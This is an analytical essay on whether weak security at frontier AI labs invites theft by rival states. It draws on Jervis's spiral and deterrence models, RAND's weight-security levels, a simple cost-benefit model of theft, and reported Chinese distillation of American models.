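# The argument that weak security at AI labs invites theft by rival states

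## Two accounts of how rivalry turns dangerous, and what AI labs have to protect

Foreign governments have reason to steal from the companies that build the most capable AI systems, above all their finished models and the research behind them. How well a company should guard these is partly a commercial and technical question, but it is also one of international politics, because a rival government may react to the security measures themselves. Some analysts fear that a visible effort to lock down AI labs would alarm rival states and speed up a race to build powerful AI. Others argue that poorly guarded labs invite theft and lead a rival to expect that the labs' own government will tolerate it. Both positions borrow from an older dispute about why states go to war, which the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1976) set out in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in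 International Politics*.

### The deterrence model and the spiral model

The chapter gives two accounts of how a government can bring on a conflict by misjudging its opponent. In both, a policy meant to prevent war helps to cause one that at least one side wanted to avoid. The accounts differ over which mistake leads to war. Jervis (1988) later summarized the two mistakes in *War and Misperception*. Wars can come about because an aggressor underestimates how willing other states are to fight, or because two states exaggerate each other's hostility when they could have bridged their differences.

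The deterrence model starts with an aggressor, an expansionist state that presses for more than it has, facing a status quo state that is broadly content with what it holds. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, lays out the sequence in his 2017 lecture notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. The status quo state makes a concession and expects better behaviour in return. The expansionist state concludes that its threats frightened the other side into conceding and that more threats will bring more concessions, so it raises its demands. When the status quo state finally issues a serious warning, the expansionist state may dismiss it, move too far and set off a war. In Van Evera's account, the status quo state misjudges what concessions will do, and the expansionist state then misjudges whether the later threats are real. Under this model, a status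 quo state should be unyielding from the start, because threats of punishment are safer than inducements.

The standard case is the Munich conference of 1938, where the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, accepted Hitler's claim to the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. In the usual telling, which Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) repeats for general readers, the deal convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight for its allies and invited him to go further. Hitler did underestimate his opponents, and in the summer of 1939 he still doubted that Britain would fight. But Jervis thinks the war would have come even without that error, because both sides preferred fighting to the concessions peace would have required. In his view the appeasers misread Hitler completely, but their critics also failed to see that only war would stop him.

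The Korean War may be a better fit. Western leaders took North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand the communist world. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) drew on Soviet documents that had since come to light and concluded that Stalin authorised the invasion only because he was sure the United States would not resist. Showing firmness beforehand has the best chance of working against an opponent like that, who acts only when he expects no resistance. Jervis saw Hitler as a different sort of problem.

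In the spiral model, both sides mainly want safety. One state threatens or punishes the other, expecting it to comply. The threat instead angers or frightens the second state, which widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force. The first state decides that its measures were too mild and adds more. Two governments with only minor differences can work themselves into a war this way. The model requires just one misperception, the false belief that pressure will improve the other side's behaviour. Contrary to the deterrence model, it implies that states should conciliate, because inducements are safer than threats.

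The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give three explanations for why a government might not notice that it is frightening its neighbour. Leaders underrate the aggressiveness of their own conduct and assume the other side knows they mean no harm, so its hostility looks like unprovoked malice. Schoolbooks and patriotic speech teach people a flattering national history, so they are unaware of the grievances others hold against them. And leaders often believe that states give in to threats, though states tend to resist them. A well-known example of the first explanation also comes from Korea. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening in self-defence, because the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. China intervened, and Jervis notes that American leaders attributed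 this to unremitting Chinese hostility.

The standard example of the spiral model is Europe before 1914, particularly the naval race between Britain and Germany. Germany built up its fleet partly to deter Britain from acting against German interests. Britain responded by building more ships and forming closer ties with France, which left Germany worse off.

The 1914 case is no clearer than Munich. Jervis suspects that Germany would have gone to war even if its leaders had known they would face Britain, France and Russia together, and he allows that the powers may have judged one another's intentions fairly accurately. But evidence that Germany wanted to expand does not refute the spiral reading. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, points out that a critic would also have to show that insecurity did not drive Germany's interest in war. Historians still disagree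 about that, so neither Munich nor 1914 is strong proof, and both are better used as illustrations of two mechanisms.

### The security dilemma

The spiral model rests on the security dilemma, in which many of the steps one state takes to protect itself leave other states less safe, even if nobody makes a mistake. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows or move to a safer neighbourhood without alarming anyone except criminals. States rarely have measures that harmless. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies.

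In the naval race, Britain and Germany each saw the threat from the other's fleet more clearly than the threat from its own. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. He was right about the German fleet, but the British often overlooked what was obvious in Germany, that Britain could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

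States cannot escape the dilemma simply by meaning well. There is no world government to enforce promises, and a neighbour that is peaceful today may have different leaders or aims in ten years. So a prudent state arms against what others might do, and when they notice, they arm too.

Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals*, a set of notes from 2018, uses "security dilemma" for conflicts in which a state knows that its defences threaten others but sees no other way to be safe, and "spiral model" for conflicts made worse by misperception. Charles Glaser's article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* links the two more closely and treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. The distinction matters in the debate over AI labs because someone can fear that better security will provoke a rival without believing that the rival is confused. If the new defences leave the rival worse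 placed, for instance by cutting off its only means of keeping up, its alarm is reasonable.

### Deterrence, resolve and a borrowed label

Jervis did not use the term "deterrence model". Van Evera notes that Jervis wrote only of "deterrence" in his 1976 chapter, and adds "model" himself because the ideas amount to one. Glaser says Jervis's term was "deterrence theory". He warns that "deterrence model" causes its own confusion, because readers take it to mean deterrence theory as a whole, when it is much narrower.

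Deterrence theory explains how threats discourage attacks, but it assumes little about the state being threatened. The deterrence model adds five assumptions, by Glaser's count. The first four are that the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, understands that the defender is a status quo power with no plans to attack it, and reads concessions as weakness. The fifth is that credibility is tightly connected across issues, so giving way in one dispute damages the defender's standing in the next. A person can accept deterrence theory's account of threats and still doubt all five assumptions about a particular rival.

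The last two assumptions depend on resolve, a state's willingness to accept losses and risks to defend something it values. Resolve is separate from strength, since a weak state may care more about an issue than a powerful one does and be more willing to fight over it. A state's reputation for resolve is what other governments believe about its resolve based on its past conduct. American leaders said they were fighting in Vietnam largely to protect their country's reputation for resolve and the non-communist governments nearby, though Jervis judges in retrospect that the feared collapse in American credibility did not happen. Large powers may have more reason than small ones to worry about their reputation. Jervis writes that a retreat that would look normal from a small state can seem in a large one a sign of weakness "inviting predation".

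Strategists also distinguish deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed or too difficult to be worth attempting, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to penalize the attacker afterwards. Applied to theft from an AI lab, denial would mean networks that an intruder cannot get into and staff whom a foreign service cannot recruit, while punishment would mean criminal charges, economic sanctions or retaliation in kind. Denial can work even if the thief knows nothing about the victim's temperament, but punishment deters only a thief who believes the victim will act. Weak security at a lab is plainly a failure of denial, but it is much harder to say whether a foreign government can infer anything from it about the likelihood of punishment.

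### A disagreement about intentions

Jervis thinks people who argue over these two models mostly disagree about a particular state: what it wants, what it would risk to get it, and how it would respond to threats or conciliation. They often talk, however, as if one theory of war must be right and the other wrong. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes allow for four situations: either threats or inducements would work, neither would, only threats would, or only inducements would. The last two are the hard cases, because the wrong approach would make things worse. Van Evera lists conditions that favour each model, including whether the other state is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one.

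As Jervis puts it, the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, and behaviour alone seldom shows which. If it did, governments would presumably notice when they were caught in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. Rising tension does not prove that there is a spiral either. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened throughout the 1930s, through exchanges of threats that ended in the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. The escalation mainly exposed a conflict that already existed, although from the outside it looks like a spiral. Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its domination of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than allow it.

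Jervis writes in *War and Misperception* that, on balance, states are more likely to overestimate the hostility of others than to underestimate it. One reason is that leaders with peaceful intentions assume everyone can see those intentions. He cites an argument by Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, that when in doubt about Soviet intentions the United States should build up its arms. If the Soviets were aggressive, the weapons would be needed, and if they were not, the only loss would be some money. This argument leaves out the possibility that the build-up itself could turn a cautious opponent into a frightened one. Anyone who says that better security at AI labs can do no harm beyond its cost is making the same kind of argument. It may still be sound if rivals find security measures less frightening than weapons, but that has to be shown.

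Because a rival's intentions are so hard to establish, Jervis prefers policies that would not fail disastrously if a guess about those intentions proved wrong. Such policies would combine firmness and a visible willingness to fight with reassurance and some regard for the other side's interests. He admits that neither governments nor scholars have worked out how to do this well. This is even harder if, as Glaser argues, a state can be both insecure and "greedy" (eager to expand for reasons other than safety), a combination that the two standard models overlook.

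### What a frontier AI lab has that a state might want

A frontier lab is a company or institute that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Its most concentrated asset is a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Together they make up the finished system, so whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the fullest public study of how to protect weights, explains that they are such an attractive target because they combine everything that went into the training: the data, the algorithmic improvements and a great deal of computing power. RAND, an American research organisation, quotes reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

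A thief skips all of that and needs only knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that its designers fixed before training began, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief can then use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to customers. The size of the weights does help the defender. The weights of leading models ran to terabytes even in 2024, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block.

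Research secrets, such as the architecture, the training methods and the many small improvements that make one lab's models better than another's, are harder to protect than model weights. An architecture contains far less information than a set of weights, so an engineer can memorize it. Many more employees also need to know it, including those who improve the model and those who make it run efficiently. A state that steals research secrets still has to pay for its own training run, but it learns how to build the next model as well as the current one. For a government with plenty of computing power, the secrets may therefore be worth more than the weights.

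The third thing of value is access to a model's outputs, which a state may be able to exploit without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains one AI model on the answers of another, which can copy many of the stronger model's capabilities without access to its weights. A related technique, model extraction, uses large numbers of queries to reconstruct a model's parameters. RAND counts both among the ways of stealing a model, although its experts were very unsure how feasible such AI-specific attacks were. A lab can limit how many queries each account makes and look for suspicious patterns, but it cannot block access entirely because it sells that access to customers.

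Hardening means any measure that makes a lab's weights and research secrets harder to steal or its staff harder to subvert. RAND identified 38 ways an attacker might reach a model's weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job applicants. It stressed that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for a gap elsewhere.

RAND grades a lab's security on five levels, each defined by the attackers it could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 would stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and level 5 would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered level 5 out of reach in 2024.

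At level 5, the upper end of that scale, a lab would keep its weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, and would protect them to the standard the United States government applies to its most sensitive classified information. RAND expected that a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. From abroad, a lab at level 2 looks like a careful company, but one at level 5 could easily look like part of a state weapons programme, whatever its actual business.

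### Two forecasts about hardening

The two models lead people to opposite expectations about security at AI labs. Those who think in terms of spirals expect tighter security to provoke rivals. A rival government that can no longer see into an American lab because of classified-grade security may conclude that the lab is close to something decisive, or that the military has taken charge of it, and race harder. It also loses a source of reassurance. Jervis remarks that Soviet spying on the United States may not have been wholly harmful, since both countries stood to gain if Moscow had convincing evidence that American motives were defensive. Those who think in terms of deterrence expect weak security to tempt rivals, whom they see as more acquisitive than frightened. In their account, a rival that steals something valuable and suffers little or no penalty concludes that it can take more, perhaps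 in other areas too. Neither forecast applies the original models directly, because those models deal with threats and concessions that governments make on purpose. Securing a lab doesn't threaten anyone with punishment, and a company that neglects security hasn't offered a foreign state anything. The deterrence argument therefore needs a rival that sees a private firm's carelessness as a sign of national weakness, much as Hitler saw Chamberlain's concessions at Munich.

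## The argument, premise by premise

Few of the people who want stronger security at AI labs set out the whole argument that weak security tempts rival states. Most defend one or two steps and take the others for granted. Put together, and stated for the United States, the argument has six premises:

1. AI labs have weak security, and rival governments can see that they do.
2. What the labs hold is worth a great deal to a state.
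3. Stealing it costs little at present and draws little punishment.
4. Rivals take the weak security, and the lack of a response to theft, as signs that the United States is unwilling to resist them.
5. Stronger security and a declared response would reduce the number of attempts.
6. Fewer thefts would make the competition between states steadier.

### What the premises assert

Much of the public evidence for weak security comes from outside investigators. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, relies on a report by Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. Gladstone also described a way to work out the structure of a small AI model from the power its hardware uses. Rival governments can read such reports and presumably learn more from their own intrusions. The premise requires rivals to know about the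 weakness, because a government decides whether to attempt a theft based on what it believes about a lab. A badly defended lab that looked well defended would attract fewer attempts than if rivals knew how weak its security was.

Hardly anyone disputes that the labs hold something valuable, but people disagree about how much a thief would gain. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in the national security news site The Cipher Brief, concerns models that companies use internally before release or never release. A state that stole a model designed to automate AI research could use it to build its own next generation of models. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) is more sceptical about how much distillation helps. He attributes the efficiency of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released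 in January 2025, mainly to a change in DeepSeek's own training methods, and expects that stopping distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress without halting it. That estimate does not apply to stolen weights, which would give the thief the finished model.

The third premise covers both what it takes to carry out a theft and what happens afterwards. Arnold calls the arrests and indictments so far "fundamentally reactive", because they catch spies who have already got in. The American government became more vocal in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. On 21 July, as Fedasiuk recounts, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while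 evading detection. By mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had not responded by putting Chinese model companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. It had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation either. So the claim that theft draws little punishment was still roughly right that autumn, despite the threat of sanctions.

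The fourth premise is about what officials in Beijing or Moscow believe, which testing a lab's network or counting prosecutions cannot reveal. In its narrow version, rivals conclude that Washington will tolerate more thefts from AI labs. In its broad version, they conclude that Washington will also give way elsewhere, for instance over Taiwan. The broad version assumes that a state's credibility in one dispute carries over to the next, which Glaser counts as part of the deterrence model. The narrow version requires only that rivals judge from past thefts how Washington will handle future ones.

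The fifth premise is that better security would lead to fewer attempts, which is a stronger claim than fewer successful thefts. Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence for RAND, explains the difference in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Deterrence by denial works only if attempts have a real downside for the attacker, who otherwise has little reason to stop trying, even if the odds of success are tiny. If hacking a lab has almost no downside, better security would reduce what the United States loses but leave its rivals as eager to try as before.

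Some people think labs cannot keep out the most capable states, or could do so only by slowing their research so much that it would not be worth it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage calls this position reasonable, since an attacker has many possible ways in and needs to succeed only once, but still considers model weights worth protecting.

Support for the last premise is thinner and mostly indirect. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They expect that making the American AI industry more resilient and developing counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons would discourage conflict. But resilience mainly protects a country against disruption, and a theft can leave the victim's systems running normally. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also assumes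 weak lab security but uses it to argue against racing, because if espionage works, rivals may keep pace with an American project however much the United States spends on it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* raises the worry that a lead nobody can steal is more worth racing for.

### Weakness as an opportunity and weakness as a signal

The first three premises describe an opportunity: a rival can see something valuable, poorly guarded and easy to take. The fourth describes a signal, from which the rival learns about its opponent's will. People often combine the two claims, as in the idea that weakness invites aggression, but either could be true without the other.

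Chinese leaders could order a theft from an AI lab even if they believed that the United States would certainly fight for its allies and retaliate for a missile strike, because states routinely spy on each other and seldom expect a serious penalty for it. Mueller describes a plausible strategy in which China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology once it exists. Under this strategy, which doesn't require Chinese leaders to think that the United States is weak, espionage would be a priority and an attack on American labs would be counterproductive.

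Suppose a rival steals a model it gains nothing from, because it lacks the chips to run it or already has one as good. If Washington identifies the thief and does nothing, the rival may still conclude that it can push harder and choose a more important target next time. That signal comes entirely from the government's response. The lab might even have had excellent security, since a trusted employee could have copied the files, and the government could have decided that a public quarrel was not worth the trouble.

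Only the signal is specific to Jervis's deterrence model. An unguarded lab would tempt a frightened state as well as an ambitious one, since a government that fears falling behind has a strong motive to steal what would help it catch up. When Mueller advises the United States to minimise "apparent vulnerabilities that might invite preventive attack", he has in mind a rival uneasy about American progress. Weakness would then invite aggression from a state that mainly wants safety, as both sides do in the spiral model. So even a long series of Chinese operations against American labs would not show whether China was greedy, insecure or both.

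The two strands also support different policies. If the problem is opportunity, the remedy is to make theft harder, and companies can start by improving security at their own labs. They will probably do too little without public money or legal requirements, because each company pays for its own security while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country. Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit conversation history, which makes it harder to extract its models' reasoning for distillation. The government still had no comprehensive policy on the subject at the time.

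If weak security invites theft because it signals that Washington is irresolute, no company can solve the problem alone. A rival is unlikely to change its mind about Washington because an AI lab improved its security, unless the government is visibly behind the improvement. The government therefore has to announce a penalty for theft beforehand and impose it when a theft occurs.

A declared penalty can serve either purpose, but the requirements differ. To remove an opportunity, the penalty has to be large and likely enough to outweigh the value of what the thief takes, which might be very large for a frontier model. To correct a belief about resolve, a smaller penalty might do if the government imposed it every time. An unenforced threat changes little if rivals are only weighing gains against penalties, but it makes things worse if they are judging American resolve, because it confirms their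 suspicion that it is weak. Mueller notes many examples from the past decade of American and Russian leaders failing to follow through on such threats. The sanctions threat of July 2026 could become another.

Hardening also limits how a state can reassure a rival. Mueller observes that a state cannot fully protect its AI industry and also leave it exposed as reassurance. Some strategists have proposed leaving it exposed, on the theory that a leader is less frightening if others can sabotage its data centres. But Mueller thinks that most measures to protect AI from attack would do little to make a rival insecure, because they add little offensive military power. If the same is true of measures against theft, someone who worries about spirals could accept a good deal of hardening, and would have more reason to object to public threats.

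### Who argues from harm and who argues from deterrence

Much of the published case for securing the labs concerns the harm a theft would do. Arnold, a political scientist, fears that China could gain lasting military and economic superiority if it reached AGI first, possibly through espionage. He thinks the labs closest to AGI resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary companies. He wants labs with high-risk models to use government-audited data centres and vetted staff, and the government to classify the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. The Cipher Brief piece proposes more modest help, including faster sharing of intelligence about foreign hackers and a single federal agency to support the industry's security. The calls to lock down American labs that circulated in 2024 were based on a similar fear, that one theft could erase the American lead and the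 time it allowed for making advanced AI safe.

These arguments support stronger security because the loss from a theft would be serious. They don't depend on what a thief concludes about American resolve, so someone could accept all of them and still believe that foreign governments regard the United States as a formidable opponent.

*America's Endangered AI* (2026), by the cybersecurity specialists Heiding and Inglis in *Foreign Affairs*, contains one of the most explicit statements of the deterrence argument, that America's "limited response and failed cyber deterrence have encouraged further aggression". They want Congress and the president to declare large-scale theft of AI intellectual property a strategic attack, to be met with economic sanctions, tighter export controls, criminal prosecution and, if necessary, cyber operations to disrupt the adversary's infrastructure. They also want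 binding minimum security rules for frontier labs, so their proposals address both the opportunity for theft and the signal that a weak response sends.

Heiding and Inglis's evidence is stronger on whether theft persisted than on whether weak American responses encouraged it. They cite a catalogue by researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, of more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. In every one, they write, the United States failed to protect its assets. But a list of successful thefts cannot show whether a firmer policy would have changed their number. The thieves could have ignored American resolve and kept returning because theft was profitable. Heiding and Inglis add that the failure let foreign competitors build industries on what they had stolen, which is a point about opportunity rather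 than encouragement.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed policy proposal. Most of the group work at RAND or at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI labs. They interviewed senior figures in the field, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities. A national AI deterrence strategy ranked first for importance but was not among the ten most cost-effective measures.

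Their reasoning starts from a gap in American policy. In October 2024 the White House adopted a policy of protecting American AI from foreign intelligence services, but it did not spell out what would happen to a state that stole from an AI lab. Private companies own the most capable systems, so it is even less clear that the government would respond as it would to an attack on a military base. The group argues that rivals may reasonably calculate that theft or sabotage carries an acceptable risk, and that this gap "invites probing and escalation". A government that works out its response only after a major theft would also risk escalation without having had a chance to prevent the theft.

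The strategy would consist of two documents. A detailed and largely classified one would guide officials on how to respond to different hostile acts, such as stealing weights, sabotaging data centres or coercing a lab's employees. A short public declaration would seek to influence rivals while leaving the government room to choose its response. Possible responses include sanctions and diplomatic penalties. Gekker and colleagues also want the government to decide beforehand how it will act when the accused state denies responsibility, since American agencies can usually identify the attacker but find it harder to prove the case in public. They aim to make hostile acts less frequent and less severe, but do not expect to stop them all. They also caution that publicly labelling AI assets as strategic could draw attackers to them.

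The group's central claim is weaker than the premise that rivals think America irresolute. A foreign government that hears nothing from Washington may conclude that Washington has not made up its mind, and a clear declaration could correct that. If it has instead concluded that Washington is unwilling to act, a declaration will persuade it only when a penalty follows. The workshop did not establish which of these is closer to what rivals believe. Participants' scores show that they considered a deterrence strategy important, but individual specialists wrote the reasoning behind it, and they present no direct evidence of how Chinese or Russian officials interpret American silence. The group acknowledges that Irregular could profit from several of its recommendations, but does not list the deterrence strategy among them.

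### How much of the argument is Jervis's

The link to Jervis is mostly a reconstruction. Arnold does not mention him, nor do Heiding and Inglis, nor do Gekker and colleagues in their case for a deterrence strategy. Writers who apply his work to AI tend to use the other half of it, the security dilemma. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, uses it to explain why the United States tightened export controls on China. Kot argues that the closer the ties between a country's companies, government and armed forces, the harder it is for foreigners to tell civilian technology from military technology, and the more they fear the worst. Applied to American labs, this would count as a warning about security measures that bring the government into the labs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also cites Jervis for the security dilemma.

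Two other papers come closer to Jervis's pair of models but are about something else. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines how language models behave when they play the leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and uses Jervis's work on misperception to help explain their mistakes. *What is Escalation?* (2024) compares the spiral and deterrence frameworks, including the idea that weakness may invite conflict, to measure how crises between states develop.

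The reconstruction makes the argument easier to test, but it attributes more to the advocates than most of them have written. Showing that credibility does not carry over from one dispute to another would undermine the broad version of the signal. It would not affect Arnold's case for military-grade security, and it would do little harm to the proposal by Gekker and colleagues, which depends only on rivals believing that the United States will respond to attacks on its AI industry.

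## Insecurity as an opportunity: what a state gains and pays by stealing

A government can decide to steal from an AI lab without holding any opinion about American resolve. It may only want to know whether the theft would pay, and that depends on five quantities. V is the value to the thief of what it hopes to take, and p is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The attempt costs c, which the thief spends whether or not it works. The chance that the victim's government catches and punishes the thief is q, and the punishment costs the thief L. The theft is worth attempting if

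pV > c + qL

The left side is the thief's average gain and the right side is its average loss. Dividing both sides by p gives (c + qL)/p, the highest value that is still safe from attempts. A thief who weighs only gains and losses will try to steal anything worth more than that and ignore anything worth less.

As an invented example, suppose that nobody punishes theft (qL = 0) and that an attempt on a poorly defended lab costs $5 million and has an even chance of success. The limit is then $10 million, and only prizes worth less than that are safe. If the lab improves its security until an attempt costs $50 million and succeeds one time in twenty (p = 0.05), the limit rises to $1 billion. Either change alone would raise it only to $100 million. Because the two effects multiply, a lab gains most from measures that make theft both more expensive and less likely to succeed.

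Nobody knows the true figures for a real lab. A thief acts on its own estimates of p and c, which may be badly wrong if the lab hides its defences. A government may also care about things that have no obvious price, such as not falling behind a rival. The formula is still useful because a security measure, a criminal charge and an export ban each change a different part of it.

### Defeating an attack and deterring one

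Suppose an attack on a hardened lab costs $50 million and succeeds one time in twenty. The attack is then worthwhile, on average, only if the target is worth more than $1 billion to the thief. That limit would protect most of what companies own, but perhaps not a frontier model. If the model is worth $10 billion to a rival state, an attempt gains the state $500 million on average, ten times its cost, so the state would go ahead even though nineteen attacks in twenty fail.

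Security can defeat an attack by making it fail, or deter it by persuading the attacker not to try. Defeating attacks is enough for a company that only wants to keep its weights. The claim that better security steadies competition between states also depends on deterrence, because a government that keeps discovering foreign intruders in its most important companies is unlikely to feel reassured that they failed. A thief who fails may also try again. If every attempt has the same one-in-twenty chance, fourteen attempts give slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once, at a total cost of $700 million for a prize worth $10 billion. In practice, the lab would learn from each failed attack, so the thief's odds would probably get worse.

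Punishment can fill the gap, and better security makes that much easier. Before the lab improved its security, a government would have needed an expected penalty (qL) of almost $5 billion to protect the $10 billion prize through punishment. Afterwards, $450 million is enough. If the thief expects to be punished half the time, the penalty itself has to be about $10 billion in the first case and $900 million in the second. A government might manage the smaller penalty with sanctions on a few large companies, but it would struggle to make the larger one believable.

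States sometimes keep trying to steal a technology despite serious defences because it is so valuable. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) uses the F-35 fighter as a warning to the labs. Jeffrey Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and worked on security at Anthropic until 2022. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the F-35's intellectual property and had good reason to protect it. China still got many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure companies among the many contractors and using that access to reach others.

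### How hard the labs are to rob

The cost of an attempt, c, includes more than hackers' salaries. Operations against well-defended targets often depend on exploiting software flaws that the maker has not yet found, and Ladish says these exploits cost millions of dollars to develop. Using one risks revealing the flaw, and once the maker fixes it, the attacker has to find another. He concludes that the most advanced states can get into almost any target but must choose with some care. When the target is a lab, c therefore includes the value of whatever else the attacker could have done with the same flaw.

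Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is at the expensive end of cyber operations. It reportedly cost around $1 billion, according to Brundage, who expected in 2025 that training a leading model would soon cost more than that, if it did not already. The comparison is loose because Stuxnet was sabotage rather than theft. But if it is even roughly right, a state could reasonably spend as much on stealing a single frontier model as was spent on one of the most elaborate cyber operations on record, provided that the theft worked.

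Evidence about p, the chance of success, comes mostly from people who have worked in or around the labs. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most labs were between levels 2 and 3 on RAND's five-level scale, too low to stop a state making a serious effort. A year later Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thought companies were adding security gradually, as fast as they thought they could afford. He thought this would not be enough to stop sophisticated states from stealing the very powerful systems he expected soon. He wrote that some companies admitted this and that others did not even aim to stop such attackers. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable models in May 2025, it did not count state programmes that specifically targeted the company among the attackers it expected to stop.

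These are informed judgements and statements of intent, not measurements, and a lab has good reasons not to publish the results of its own break-in tests. But the judgements and statements all support the same conclusion, and the labs have no obvious motive to make their security sound worse than it is.

Security at AI labs is weak partly because stronger security would slow research. Restricting access to a model's weights makes it harder for some researchers to contribute, and dividing up knowledge of the algorithms leaves fewer people able to notice mistakes. Brundage points out that no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, so no company acting alone could accept a measure that halved its research speed. Ladish guessed that reaching security level 5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put a company that paid for it at a disadvantage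 to competitors that did not.

Brundage nevertheless disagrees with people who think state attackers cannot be stopped, though he suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too costly. Weights are easier to protect, partly because of their size and partly because almost nobody needs direct access to them. Customers and even most researchers only need to send the model questions and receive answers. A data centre could therefore limit how much data leaves and in what form, require several people to approve any transfer of the weights, and guard the building and its cables.

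He also gives examples of security that has held. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on San Francisco or New York. In a case closer to AI, the organisations that underpin secure internet connections routinely protect secret cryptographic keys worth billions of dollars to a thief, while billions of people use the service. Neither case is quite like an AI lab, where the valuable thing changes every few months and runs on thousands of chips, but they are evidence against the claim that something cannot be both heavily used and well protected.

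His goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. This is a demanding standard, because once c exceeds the cost of recreating the model, theft isn't worthwhile even for a thief who is certain to succeed and will never be punished. If the thief might fail, a lower c is enough, since deterrence depends on c divided by p. But the standard assumes the thief could build the model itself, and a state that cannot get enough advanced chips may be willing to spend far more on theft than the model cost its makers.

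### What thieves have taken so far

Most of what is publicly known concerns distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through services that resell it. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a US House committee, and Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities.

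In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies named in February. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

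For an argument about rival states, the most important words in the advisory may be that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is far short of saying that the government directed it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but did not instruct companies to distil American models. So a company usually decides whether distillation is worthwhile, and its government either approves or does not mind.

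Some details in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The finding that large-scale distillation took place does not depend on this detail, because the companies whose models were distilled had reached similar conclusions from their own records. The advisory's account of which models DeepSeek used is less certain.

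Whether distillation is theft is disputed. Developers everywhere distil models, often their own, and Reuters describes the practice as legal. The American complaint is that the companies got the answers through false accounts and in breach of the terms of service. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where there was real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

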